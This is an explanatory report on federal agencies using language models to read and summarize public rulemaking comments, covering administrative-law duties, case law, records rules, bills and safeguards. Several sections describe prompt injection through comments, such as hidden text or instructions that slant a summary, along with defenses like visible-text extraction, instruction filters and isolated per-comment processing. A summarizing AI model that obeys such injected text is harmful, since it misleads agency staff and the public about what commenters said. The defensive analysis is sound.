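Under Section 553, an agency may issue a final rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". The statute doesn't specify who must consider it, or how. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency has considered the comments if, for example, a language model condenses the 804 texts in the invented ammonia docket into ten pages and agency staff read only those pages.

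The nearest precedent concerns summaries written by people. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, quote a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, that "dependence on severely skewed staff summaries may breach the decisionmaker's statutory duty" to consider comments. The wording implies that officials may rely on a summary that isn't severely skewed, but it is unclear how far the ruling extends. If an injected instruction reversed the balance of opinion in a summary, a court might well call it severely skewed. That description would be harder to apply to a summary that reported 803 texts accurately and left out only the engineer's warning about freezers, even though the omission could do more damage to the rule.

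### Judging the agency by its final rule

Ascher and Lewis wrote for a symposium on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act that the Yale Journal on Regulation published in February 2026. Other contributors doubt that courts will care how an agency reads its comments. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that nothing in the Act forbids agencies from using software to gather or synthesize information. The agency has to base its final rule on evidence, respond to significant comments and explain the rule coherently. A court will strike down a rule that falls short of these requirements, whether or not the agency used AI. If the rule meets them, Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to examine the agency's use of AI unless something else suggests overreliance.

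Agencies also benefit from the presumption of regularity. Courts assume that officials have done their duty unless someone produces strong evidence that they haven't, so an agency that says it considered the comments rarely has to prove it.

Jones and Ünel note that agencies already frequently hire contractors to read and summarize comments, so delegation is not new either. They also doubt that the existing process involves as much reflection as the Act's drafters intended. In their account, interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, while agencies essentially finish the rule beforehand and write their responses to protect it in court. If they are right, the deliberation that an AI summary replaces is less careful than critics suppose. But nearly all the offices in GAO's survey had made substantive changes because of comments, so reading them evidently matters at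 least sometimes.

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese includes sifting comments among the routine tasks that agencies might otherwise give to junior staff or interns. He would also allow AI to do more fundamental work if the agency validates the tool. He argues that deliberately refusing to use a tool that demonstrably outperforms people "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious". But he doesn't consider efficiency alone sufficient. When he asked ChatGPT about the national ozone standard, it confidently recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The EPA couldn't rely on that answer because the agency sets only one such standard per pollutant, so it can't measure how often the model is right.

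Sorting comments is a repeatable task, which makes it much easier to validate. But agencies do not yet fully meet Coglianese's own test. None of the federal tools described earlier seems to have a published error rate, and the British evaluations mostly measured common themes, not objections that an agency is legally required to answer.

### Whether someone has to engage with the comments

Aida argues that the law treats written work as a proxy for thought. A detailed response used to be reasonable evidence that someone had engaged with a comment, because writing the response took effort. With a language model, an agency can produce such text with little effort. In her hypothetical housing rulemaking, the public sees more individual replies than usual and the process looks unusually responsive, but possibly nobody at the agency has read even the best comments in full.

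Aida also thinks that writing can change the writer's mind. An official who has to defend a rule against a good objection may start to doubt the rule, and an employee whose manager wants a rebuttal may develop qualms while drafting it. An agency that has a model write the first draft loses some of these chances to reconsider. She acknowledges that officials often become attached to a proposal long before the comments arrive, but thinks AI could make this much worse. She adds that if AI made compliance easier, there would be less reason to simplify the procedure, so agencies could end up keeping all of its steps with fewer of the benefits.

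In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling objects to the phrase "human in the loop", which agencies and vendors use to reassure people that someone will check the output. Her example is DOGE's plan for cutting regulations, which allowed lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule. She argues that officials with a legal duty to give reasons must write those reasons themselves, because a busy person editing someone else's draft is tempted to accept its framing. In the British transport tests, people seemed to stay close to the labels they were correcting, which is consistent with this.

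Her argument would also stop agencies from having contractors write their reasons, so a court that accepted it would restrict more than AI. It applies less clearly to reading comments. Staff who wrote every response themselves but worked from a model's summary would meet her demand about writing and could still miss the freezer problem.

Ascher and Lewis look for minimum standards in existing law. Courts already require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, they argue, an agency that uses a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results. People at the agency must also deliberate about the rule and make their own effort to review the comments. Due process can disqualify an official with an "unalterably closed mind". Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger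 who has met that standard, but they suggest that a prompt could leave a model unable to identify a criticism as valid.

Ascher and Lewis apply these standards to the DOGE plan, which allotted 0.01 seconds of human review to each comment. At that rate, which few lawyers would defend, staff would finish all 10,000 comments in the ammonia docket in 100 seconds. Ascher and Lewis accept that real human involvement would change their analysis, and they set aside less extreme uses of AI. Those include the one closest to what agencies describe, in which staff start with a model's summary, look up some of the original comments and then write the responses.

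Models are also hard to explain. Jones and Ünel warn that if staff ask a model to justify its output, they may be unable to confirm that the answer reflects how the model reached it. Officials can also hide their real motives, and courts deal with that by policing procedure instead. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues against giving AI the same latitude, because courts have to tolerate human imperfection but agencies can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath and have whistleblower protections that encourage candor. This argument is stronger against a model that recommends a policy than against one that summarizes comments. Anyone who compares the summary with the engineer's letter can see that the model left out page five, even if nobody can explain why.

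The Harvard essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, treats the model as a diligent junior employee whose work needs close supervision. Some of that work is hard to check. An agency lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with all relevant decisions means repeating much of the research. Checking that a comment summary is complete also means redoing much of the work. The essay suggests that agencies might have to avoid such uses if they can't verify the results, though it presents this as good practice, not as a rule that courts would enforce.

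Prompt injection, which none of these writers discusses, weakens the comparison with a junior employee, who wouldn't mistake a commenter for the boss.

The two sides disagree most about an agency that relies on a complete and accurate summary. Jones and Ünel's reasoning suggests that its rule would survive a legal challenge, while Aida would still ask whether anyone had engaged with the comments. If the summary omits a significant comment and the agency never answers it, the rule is vulnerable to legal challenge under either view.

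### One inadequately answered objection

The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how much trouble one objection can cause an agency. The EPA had planned to limit ozone-forming pollution from 23 states. It chose pollution controls by finding the point where spending more would improve air quality only slightly. Courts then blocked the EPA from applying the plan to 12 states that accounted for over 70% of the emissions it was meant to address. The challengers asked whether the same controls would still be cost-effective for the remaining states.

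In its final rule, the EPA said the plan would continue for the remaining states if others dropped out, but it didn't explain why the controls would still make sense. The five justices in the majority said this showed only that the EPA knew about the problem, and because "awareness is not itself an explanation", they put the plan on hold.

The justices disagreed about whether anyone had raised the objection. The closest comment was one sentence on page 14 of a letter from the Air Stewardship Coalition, which warned that the EPA would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it changed its mind about the states' own plans. The majority took this as notice that a different group of states might need different controls. Justice Barrett, in dissent, read it as a complaint about timing, because the coalition was objecting that the EPA had proposed a federal plan before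 it finished rejecting the state plans.

The EPA had also read the comment as a complaint about timing and answered it as one. Four justices agreed with this reading, yet it contributed to the EPA's defeat. If a summarizer had tagged the comment "timing", a reviewer would probably have approved the tag. A reviewer could likewise approve the tag "installation cost" on the engineer's letter.

Suppose the ammonia rule becomes final without mentioning freezers, and a warehouse company sues. Its lawyers search the docket for "freezer" and find the engineer's letter. In *Ohio*, the majority asked whether the comments had given the agency notice of the objection "in substance, if not in form". The engineer discusses the problem under its own heading and gives the temperatures at which the test fails, so her letter might satisfy even the dissenters. If the agency replied that the summary omitted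 the point and its staff never saw it, that defense would be weak, because the agency received the letter and chose how to read it.

In *Ohio*, the majority also relied on the EPA's own actions as evidence that it had understood the challengers' objection. If the summarizer left out the freezer problem, the agency's actions would show no such awareness, and the company would have to rely on the letter alone.

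An agency can't easily repair the omission later. After oral argument in *Ohio*, the EPA published a detailed explanation of why the number of states didn't affect its choice of controls. The majority refused to consider it, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. If staff find the engineer's letter after publication, the agency may have to reopen the rulemaking.

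*Ohio* has limits as a precedent. The Court decided only that the challengers were likely to win, and it applied the Clean Air Act's own provisions on judicial review. It also noted that the EPA didn't have to address every possible combination of states. Barrett argued that any failure to explain might have been harmless, because the controls didn't seem to depend on the number of states. The majority declined to consider that argument because the government hadn't made it. An agency could make the argument in the ammonia case, but would probably lose on it if the engineer is right about the test.

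### What a challenger could learn about the AI

The warehouse company doesn't need to know that the agency used AI, because it can compare the public comments with the published responses. Proving that a summary was severely skewed is harder, because the challenger has to see the summary. Three sets of rules affect whether it can.

The administrative record is the collection of documents that a court reviews. *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials* describes a 2017 Justice Department memorandum that excludes from the record internal documents and anything else reflecting the agency's deliberations before a decision. On that view, the record leaves out prompts, draft summaries and probably the final summary that officials read, and courts allow additions only under narrow exceptions.

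Ascher makes the opposing argument in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule and to explain any computer model they use. He thinks the public can therefore argue that agencies must disclose the AI product, the prompts and the outputs, though he concedes this duty may not cover every use. His argument seems stronger if the final rule cites the model's results, such as the share of commenters who opposed monthly testing, than if staff used the model only to find relevant passages.

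Making that argument in court is risky. The disclosure duty comes largely from decisions such as *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), not from the wording of the Act. The symposium's closing post, Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, reports a warning from Adam Crews, another contributor, that today's courts, which focus on statutory text, might overturn *Portland Cement* if challengers use it to demand disclosure of AI. Challengers to rules that have nothing to do with AI could then no longer rely on it either.

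The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, offers another route. Agencies may withhold documents that are part of their deliberations, but in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, an appeals court held that the EPA couldn't use this exception to withhold part of a computer program called OMEGA, because that part wasn't deliberative. A requester could use the ruling to seek a summarizer's code. It's less clear whether agencies must release prompts. A standard instruction to sort comments by theme works much like software, while a prompt that reveals which changes officials were considering looks more like deliberation. The housing department has already withheld documents under labels such as "deliberative AI input".

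Requests and court orders are useless if the agency has deleted the material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains what agencies have to keep. Prompts and outputs are likely to be federal records if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. But an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one it uses to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists.

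That exception seems to cover the partial summaries that a model produces before merging them into a final one. If the agency deletes them, nobody can work out whether the model left the freezer problem out of its partial summary of the engineer's letter or dropped it during the merge. The National Archives also doesn't count commercial products such as ChatGPT as federal records, so an agency need not preserve the version it used. A challenger could run the same prompts on a newer model, but a different result would prove little about the original summary. The guidance doesn't cover evidence for litigation, so an agency that expects a lawsuit may still have to keep material it could otherwise destroy.

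Some information may never have been available to the agency. Another symposium post in Notice & Comment gives the example of SweetREX, a government AI tool for revising regulations that relies mainly on Google's Gemini. The government is unlikely to know fully how Google trained that model.

Outside rulemaking, judges have reached different conclusions about whether people's AI prompts are protected from disclosure in court cases. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes one court that rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege, partly because an AI platform isn't an attorney. The court reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a plaintiff without a lawyer had used AI to prepare her case. These decisions are of limited use against an agency, because a court reviewing a rule usually considers only the administrative record and doesn't order the agency to hand over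 other documents.

### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public lawsuit or ruling that challenges a federal rule because AI read the comments. The known lawsuits seek documents. Student Defense (2025) sued the Education Department after it didn't answer the group's request for documents that July. The complaint relies on reports that agencies may use AI to review and answer comments, so the lawsuit isn't evidence that the department did. Democracy Forward, another legal group, sued for documents about the wider use of AI to cut regulations. It points out that Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, has suggested using AI to summarize comments.

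The EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas finding could become a more direct test. Environmental groups, apparently concerned by the EPA's notice about AI, used their comments on the repeal to demand a "detailed disclosure" of any AI use, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). They argued that failing to disclose it would violate procedural requirements. The EPA issued the repeal on February 12, 2026, and health and environmental groups sued six days later, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026). So far, there is no sign that AI is among their arguments.

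Ascher argues that even if an agency has no duty to disclose its use of AI, it probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal or policy case for disclosure. If the agency ignores the comment, challengers can attack the failure to respond as they would with any other unanswered objection.

In a related case, a court ruled against HHS in September 2026 over grant solicitations that cited fake studies. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) blames AI for the citations. A fake study is easier to discover than a missing response, because anyone can look up the study, while noticing a missing response requires first finding the comment among thousands of others.

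Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules associated with AI, according to SEJ's excerpt from Bloomberg. Jones and Ünel think that learning about AI use could persuade a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons to rule against it, which gives agencies a motive to disclose as little as possible. Challengers have little need to raise AI if they can point to an unanswered comment. A court could therefore strike down a rule because an AI summary omitted an argument, without anyone in the case knowing that the agency had used AI.

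## Proposed safeguards and the evidence behind them

A lawsuit can make an agency answer a comment it overlooked, but only after the rule is final. Other safeguards could prevent the mistake, including software features, checks by staff, controls on who can comment, and rules for agencies' use of AI. Researchers have tested few of these on public comments, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning or on evidence from other fields.

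### Reading only visible text

An agency can keep hidden instructions from the model by converting each attachment to an image and running character recognition on the image, which will not pick up white text on a white page. Alternatively, it can extract the text as usual and delete any that is transparent, tiny or the same color as the background.

Either method would probably have removed the white or tiny text in the known cases from arXiv, Brazil and Connecticut, but would not have stopped the attacks in the British consensus experiment, which used ordinary, readable language.

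Both methods can also damage honest comments. Character recognition makes mistakes, and a lost minus sign would turn the refrigeration engineer's −25°C into 25°C, a temperature at which the prescribed test works. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as the invisible layer that makes many scanned PDFs searchable and the image descriptions that some documents include for blind readers. It would be safer to extract both versions and have an employee open any file where they differ substantially. Comparing them would also show how often commenters hide text, which nobody seems to have measured.

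### Screening comments for instructions

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalog of design patterns for AI agents, describes a typical filter. Before any text reaches the model, software checks it for known attack phrases, attempts to redefine the model's role, and encoding that disguises an instruction. The software can then log the attempt, reject or clean the text, or alert someone. The main drawback is that the filter can flag harmless text as an attack.

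An agency has to consider what a comment argues, so it can't reject one just because it looks suspicious. But it can tolerate quite a few false alarms if the filter only alerts staff. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of the genuine texts in the invented ammonia docket. Staff would have about 40 extra texts to read, which would take less than seven hours at ten minutes each. If the filter deleted the texts it flagged, the engineer's letter would have a one-in-20 chance of being lost.

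Long comments are harder to screen. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a weakness in filters that check whether a customer's question is on topic. Such a filter makes one decision about the whole text, so an attacker can get an unrelated request past it by adding a relevant one. In a public comment, six pages of real argument could hide one manipulative sentence in the same way. Checking each paragraph separately would help, but it would also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

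Defenses against prompt injection have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes filings that cite research in which such attacks had success rates above 90%. Several companies told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had requested the filings, that AI agents therefore need at least one control that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model.

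### Processing each comment separately

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some injections will get through. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system's design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. A summarizer doesn't need to send email, browse the web or change files, so an agency loses little by removing those abilities. Removing them matters most for "agentic" tools like the Transportation Department's comment analyzer.

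But an attacker doesn't need any of those abilities to slant a summary. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant plans to read the user's calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can change the contents of the email. For the same reason, a summarizer without tools could still write a misleading summary.

The most relevant of the paper's designs is for summarizing product reviews, which strangers also write and which may also contain instructions. Applied to the ammonia docket, it would work like this:

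1. A model reads one comment, without seeing any of the others.
2. It fills in a form, choosing a stance and one or more themes from fixed lists.
3. Ordinary software rejects any answer that isn't on the lists.
4. Ordinary software also counts the answers, so no model reads the comments together.

The comment addressed to AI systems could then change only its own entry. Its author could make it count toward every theme, but could have done the same by raising every theme in the comment. Someone who submits hundreds of comments can still distort the totals, with or without an injection.

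This protection follows from the design, and the paper doesn't test it against attacks. Gudiño and colleagues tested a similar but looser defense. It is looser because it passes free-text bullet points to the summarizing model, and those could still contain an injected instruction.

Fixed fields mainly disadvantage minority arguments. If "freezer testing" isn't on the list of themes, the form has no place for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that users may overlook relevant categories, and suggest asking a model to propose some. If the model uses only the proposed rule, the list is safe from injection but may omit freezer testing. Using the comments might add it, but would also let an injected instruction influence the list.

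A free-text box for other arguments creates a similar dilemma. It would give the engineer's warning a place on the form, but it would also let an attacker pass text to the next model. An agency could instead ask the model whether the comment makes an argument that isn't on the list, and accept only a yes or no and a page number. An employee would then open page five of the engineer's letter. An injected instruction could produce a false "yes", but that would only lead an employee to the comment containing the instruction. The model would still have to recognize that the freezer problem is a new argument.

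Another of the paper's designs lets software move text without a second model reading it. One model picks out a passage, the software stores it under a label, and other models can refer only to the label. An agency could use this to copy exact quotations from comments into a report for staff. An instruction in a comment might end up in the report, but a person would read it there, not a model.

### Links from the summary to the comments

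Source links connect each statement in a summary to the passages that support it. They help staff catch invented or exaggerated claims, and staff who follow a link to a manipulative comment may notice that it contains an instruction to the model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider adding links to sources in their review summarizer and identify several drawbacks. Readers have to open the sources, and may have to count them, because one point can come from a single review and another from many. Models also don't always cite the right passage, and attackers who can see which passages a model cites can write new ones to match. Links also don't show why a summary leaves something out, so an attack that removes a competitor's strengths may go unnoticed. An argument missing from a summary of public comments may go unnoticed for the same reason.

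An agency could also use the links in reverse, by having software list every comment that the summary doesn't cite. The engineer's letter probably wouldn't be on that list, because the summary might cite it for installation costs. Listing uncited paragraphs instead would find page five, but also many greetings, repetitions and personal details. If the 804 texts average six paragraphs and the summary cites a third of them, staff would have more than 3,200 paragraphs to look through. Nobody seems to have tested how many significant comments this would recover.

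### Random samples

Staff can also read some of the comments themselves. Suppose they draw a random 300 of the 10,000 comments in the ammonia docket. The chance that the sample includes the engineer's letter is

300 / 10,000 = 3%

If staff read a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 comments, they would miss an argument made in only one comment 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, they would have to read 9,500 comments. If k people make the same argument in separate comments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.97^k.

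| Comments making the argument | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

Random checks alone will not reliably find rare arguments. Sampling after deduplication improves the odds, but reading 300 of the 804 remaining texts would take 50 hours at ten minutes each and give a 37% chance of finding the engineer's letter. Sampling would also miss a new argument that someone added to a form letter if the software had already grouped her comment with the copies.

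Random samples are much better at measuring common errors. If staff check the model's tags on 300 random comments and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it mistags fewer than about 1% of all comments. That would be a good result for a tagging tool, though up to about 100 of 10,000 comments could still have the wrong tag.

### Outliers and arguments made only once

Staff can improve their chances of catching problems by choosing which comments to read. They could start with those on which several models disagree, as Najera and colleagues propose, or with those least like the others.

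Software that assesses each text as a whole would probably miss the engineer's letter. Comparing individual paragraphs would flag her page on freezers, but it would also flag jokes, digressions and comments meant for another docket.

Safeguards for duplicate comments are more promising, because software can compare each letter with the campaign's template and show staff only what the sender added. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) advises agencies to use software with better search options for finding the unique content of comments, and suggests that they might post only the parts of mass comments that differ. Either measure would keep an argument added to a form letter from being lost with the copies. Neither would help much with Campaign E, where a language model had reworded every letter.

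An agency could also have the model list the arguments in each comment, group matching arguments, and put any argument that appears only once on a separate list. The British transport department's "golden insights" are a similar idea. If a fifth of the 804 texts contained an argument that nobody else made, the list would have about 160 entries, and an employee who spent two minutes on each could review it in less than six hours.

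Deciding which arguments match is difficult. If the model treats "food access" and "access to food" as different arguments, the list fills up with false one-offs. If it treats the engineer's warning as another complaint about monthly testing, the list omits the warning. No published study seems to have compared random sampling, outlier reading and lists of one-off arguments on the same docket, but researchers could do so by adding known arguments to a set of old comments.

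### Whether human review catches a model's errors

Nearly every agency that describes a comment tool promises human review, but there is little direct evidence of how well that review works. No published study seems to have measured how often agency staff notice that an AI summary has left out an argument.

The British tests provide some indirect evidence. Reviewers corrected many of Consult's labels, so people catch errors when they have the response in front of them. But the gap between the transport department's blind tests and its live pilots suggests they also let some errors pass. Checking a summary is harder because the comments aren't next to it.

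Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that requiring human approval can itself be a safety risk, because tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but they don't measure how often this happens. The worry is plausible for dockets too, where a reviewer may approve hundreds of correct tags before reaching a wrong one.

Skerry argues that checking an AI-written rulemaking record, including looking for what is missing, would probably take longer than having experts write it, but she gives no timings. Her claim seems doubtful for checking tags, since British reviewers typically took about 20 seconds per response. It is more convincing for finding omissions in a long summary.

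Dooling recommends reversing the usual order by "letting algorithms into our loop, not the other way around", in a passage quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. For comments, this could mean that staff read and tag them first, then use a model to look for anything they missed. Staff would form their own view before seeing the model's output, so an injected instruction would have little influence on that view. However, the agency would save almost no reading time, so it might do this only for long technical submissions, which are also the ones that British officials read individually in the water review.

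An agency could test its human reviewers by deleting known arguments from some summaries and counting how many of the deletions they notice. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. The test would take some staff time, but it would give the agency an error rate for the whole process instead of for the model alone.

### CAPTCHAs and identity checks

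A CAPTCHA is a test, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus, meant to tell people from software. According to Revesz, Regulations.gov was using one called reCAPTCHA v2 in 2024, and the government was working on further checks. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies with their own comment websites consider something similar.

A CAPTCHA makes it harder to submit thousands of comments through a web form. But someone can pass it and then paste in text from a chatbot, and it doesn't verify the name on the comment. Organizers of mass campaigns may not use the web form, because Regulations.gov has a programming interface for submitting comments in bulk. The Administrative Conference considers this interface useful because it helps agencies manage large submissions from organizations they can identify.

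The conference notes that identity checks are different because they force commenters to prove who they are. They might have prevented much of the fraud in the 2017 net neutrality docket, but they could heavily burden honest commenters. A warehouse worker who wants to report an ammonia leak without telling her employer might not comment if she had to prove her identity. People without suitable documents or a smartphone might be unable to comment.

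CAPTCHAs also burden commenters, particularly those who can't see the pictures well or have trouble using a mouse. There seem to be no published figures on how many people give up on commenting because of either kind of check. Without such figures, an agency can't tell whether a drop in comments means less fraud or fewer honest commenters.

The Administrative Conference suggests letting people report comments falsely submitted in their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove or anonymize them. If the agency relies on such a comment, it should keep an anonymized copy in the docket and disclose this in the final rule. Honest commenters would have nothing extra to do, but reporting works only for people who discover that someone has used their name. An agency could find more fake comments by contacting a random sample of senders. If 10% of 20,000 emails were fake, a sample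 of 300 would include about 30 fakes. Sampling works here because the problem is common, although some people won't reply.

Some abuses have even simpler solutions. The count on Regulations.gov was easy to inflate because the comment form asked anyone attaching a file how many people the file represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad found from archived copies of the website that the government removed the question on September 4, 2026. It relabeled the count a week later, and neither change made it harder to comment.

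### The White House memo and "high-impact" AI

The main federal policy on agencies' use of AI is a memo that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, the memo aims to promote innovation and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers. It sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this category replaced two Biden administration categories, one for AI that affected people's rights and one for AI that affected their safety.

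Under the White House memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that are binding or have legal or other significant effects, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, impact assessments and monitoring, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

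A federal regulation has a legal effect, so whether a comment tool is high-impact depends on what counts as a "principal basis". The EPA doesn't classify its Region 8 pilot, which summarizes comments and drafts responses, as high-impact because it doesn't consider the output the principal basis for any decision. That is reasonable if staff read the comments and treat the model's work as a rough draft. But if they read only the summary, it becomes the main basis for what they know about the public's objections. The classification therefore depends on human review, which the agency hasn't shown to be effective.

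The definition also suits tools that produce a result about a particular person or company. Greenberg Traurig lists two EPA tools in the high-impact category. One is deployed and helps choose hazardous-waste sites for inspection. The other, not yet deployed, looks for violations of lead-paint rules. A company can point to an inspection as the result of such a tool. When a summarizer leaves out the freezer problem, the omission can affect every refrigerated warehouse in the country, but nobody makes a decision about freezers that the summarizer's output could be the basis for.

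The memo's minimum practices don't apply to the pilot because it falls outside the category. The EPA can still test the pilot voluntarily, and may have done so, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

### Advice from the Administrative Conference

The conference adopted its advice on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Agencies don't have to follow it. The conference recommended a shared deduplication tool and suggested that organizers submit one letter with many signatures instead of thousands of copies. Campaign A in the ammonia docket would then arrive as a single comment with 4,100 names. This would save work, but signers would lose the chance to add a paragraph of their own.

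The conference also advises agencies to flag, where feasible, comments they identify as computer-generated, and to disclose in the final rule if they relied on any. It defines such comments as those whose substance comes from software rather than people. A letter that a chatbot drafts from a worker's own account of a leak would probably fall outside that definition, because its substance comes from the worker.

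Most of this advice concerns what agencies receive. The conference recommends "reliable and appropriate software" for reading comments but does not explain how to establish that software is reliable. It also declines to address how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on one side. Marcum and Paine report that the conference asked the public in October 2026 for information on how agencies process comments, so it may soon go further.

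Advocacy groups had worried that the 2021 advice would discourage ordinary campaigns. Their statement on an earlier draft, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, said that agencies must not treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones. The final advice states that widespread participation, including through mass comments, is not a problem in itself.

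### Bills in Congress

The bill that deals most directly with AI-written comments is the Comment Integrity and Management Act. The Office of Congressman Clay Higgins, its sponsor, argues that automated comments drown out real people and create a false picture of public opinion. Representative James Comer offered a revised text in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It would require agencies to:

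- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments in a form that both people and software can read;
- adopt and publish policies on mass and computer-generated comments within a year.

The Office of Management and Budget would have 240 days to issue guidance, and the Government Accountability Office would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are. That report could provide the first estimate across federal dockets.

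The text requires agencies to verify who submitted a comment, not who wrote it, so a person could still send a letter written by a chatbot. This protects people who need help writing, but does little about a campaign that rewords its letter for each sender. The labels might do more, since the definition of a mass comment includes "substantively identical" letters and would seem to cover Campaign E. The agency would first have to recognize those letters as a campaign, but a summarizer could then use the labels to keep 300 versions of one argument from dominating a summary.

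Comer's text does not regulate how agencies use AI to read comments. It does not require them to test for prompt injection, check summaries for omissions or disclose the use of a model.

The House passed an earlier version by voice vote without opposition in May 2024, according to Government Executive's *House bill targets AI-generated comments in rulemaking* (2024). The new version was more contentious. LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) records that a committee voted 24 to 19 on July 22 to send an amended bill to the full House. The bill will have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

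As introduced in the Senate, the *American Voices in Federal Lands Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would allow the Bureau of Land Management to consider comments only from US citizens and require it to add a CAPTCHA to its comment system. The official summary doesn't explain how the bureau would check citizenship. Any reliable check would probably require identity documents, and the rule would exclude even legal residents who live beside federal land.

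Senator John Barrasso, the bill's lead sponsor, said he was concerned after the bureau couldn't tell him who had sent the many negative comments on a plan for public lands in Wyoming. He asked whether China, AI or bots could have sent them, but didn't offer evidence that they had (Office of Senator John Barrasso, *Senate Energy Committee Advances Bills Important to Wyoming*). The committee approved a substitute version of the bill on December 17, 2025, and the bill hasn't advanced since, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket (*American Voices in Federal Lands Act*, 2025).

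A third bill, H.R. 67, would encourage agencies to use AI. It mainly concerns reviews of existing regulations, but Skerry reports that it would also add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments. Public Citizen opposes it.

### Disclosure

Disclosure can help people outside the agency find errors, though it doesn't prevent them. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, requested disclosure in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment. According to Ascher, the organization asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product, how the agency had chosen and bought it, and what data had trained it. It also requested the prompts and outputs, and asked how staff had used and checked them and whether anyone outside the agency had been involved.

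Public Citizen proposes broader disclosure. Agencies would label documents produced wholly or partly by AI, explain in plain language how each system affects the public, and publish reports comparing AI with human alternatives. It also wants testing before deployment, human verification, and a way for people to complain about decisions made with AI. The comparison reports could supply the error rates that agencies haven't published.

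Knowing which product an agency used can matter. At the panel that Government Executive covered, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worried that officials might use Grok. That chatbot, made by one of Elon Musk's companies, has produced racist comments and echoed Musk's opinions. But anyone checking for bias would also need to see the prompt to tell whether it was slanted, and to compare the output with the comments to find missing arguments.

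Publishing prompts and filters lets attackers study them. An agency could reduce this risk by waiting until the comment period closes, when it is too late to use the information in a comment on that docket. Attackers could still use it against later dockets if the agency kept the same system.

The tags are probably safer to publish than the filters, and more useful to commenters. If the agency posted each comment's tags while it was still working on the final rule, the engineer could see that the model had filed her letter under "installation cost" and write to correct it. Some commenters would object to accurate tags, and staff would need time to answer them. Many others would never check the docket again, so the agency could still miss arguments that the tags left out.
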